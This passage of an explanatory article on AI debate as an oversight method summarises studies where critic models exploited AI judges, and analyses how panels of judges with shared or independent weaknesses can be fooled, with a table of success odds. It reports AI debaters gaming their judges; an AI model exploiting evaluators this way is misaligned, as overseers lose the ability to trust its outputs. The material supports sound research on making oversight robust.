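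Wells and colleagues don't put much weight on the improvement. The published curves come from a single random starting point, and the researchers spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than those for the comparison without a critic. They blame the exploitation mainly on the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reward for honesty. Kenton and colleagues got better results with word limits on the critic, harder problems and more capable models. The two projects differed in too many ways for us to tell which of these helped, but both teams saw critics exploit the judge.

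*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* raises a different doubt. With an unchanging judge, accuracy fell in consultancy as the AI systems became more capable, but stayed level in debate. However, debate was barely more accurate than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of each image. The opponent may have helped mostly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than by leading it to the truth through better arguments.

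Human judges differ from these AI judges in ways that could help or hurt. A person can notice a suspicious pattern and become warier, whereas most of the AI judges stayed fixed throughout training. But Kenton and colleagues used similar models with similar training as judge and debaters, and they warn that a person supervising a far more capable system may fail in different ways. Persuasive wrong arguments may also be harder to tell from sound ones on questions about values than in mathematics, which has definite answers.

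AI judges, rather than people, may give most of the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues expect this because people can't read millions of words of an AI system's work quickly enough. People would design the rules and check samples of the results. Wells and colleagues assume that developers would first train the AI judge to agree with human verdicts on a small set of debates. The AI judge could then learn human biases from those verdicts, and debaters could practise on it far more often than on any person.

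### Panels with different weaknesses

Several judges might be harder to exploit than one. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. A panel may make it harder for dishonest debaters to win through a judge's systematic errors, but only if its members have different biases.

The earlier example of a judge fooled by one speech in 50 shows how much this could matter. Suppose three such judges vote, and which speeches fool one judge is unrelated to which fool the others. A single speech then fools at least two of the three about once in 850 attempts.

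| Speeches the debater can test | One judge, or three with the same weakness | Three judges with unrelated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 87% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 69% |

A mixed panel makes the debater search for longer, but a long enough search still succeeds. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore argue that what matters is how judges do on the worst claims a debater could reach, not on average ones. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments tested only the average case, because they assigned the statements the debaters argued for.

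Real panels will fall somewhere between the last two columns. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how far AI judges make the same mistakes. On one test, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of the same Qwen3 language model and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of the same MiniMax model, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. This may be why Carro and colleagues saw only a modest gain when mixed AI panels discussed a debate.

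People differ in knowledge and experience more than copies of a model do, but they can still share weaknesses. The briefcase debate, for example, misled most of its judges. Developers could measure how much judges' weaknesses overlap by having the same people judge many debates separately and checking whether they get the same ones wrong. They would need to repeat the check during training, because training against a panel rewards debaters most for exploiting weaknesses its members share.
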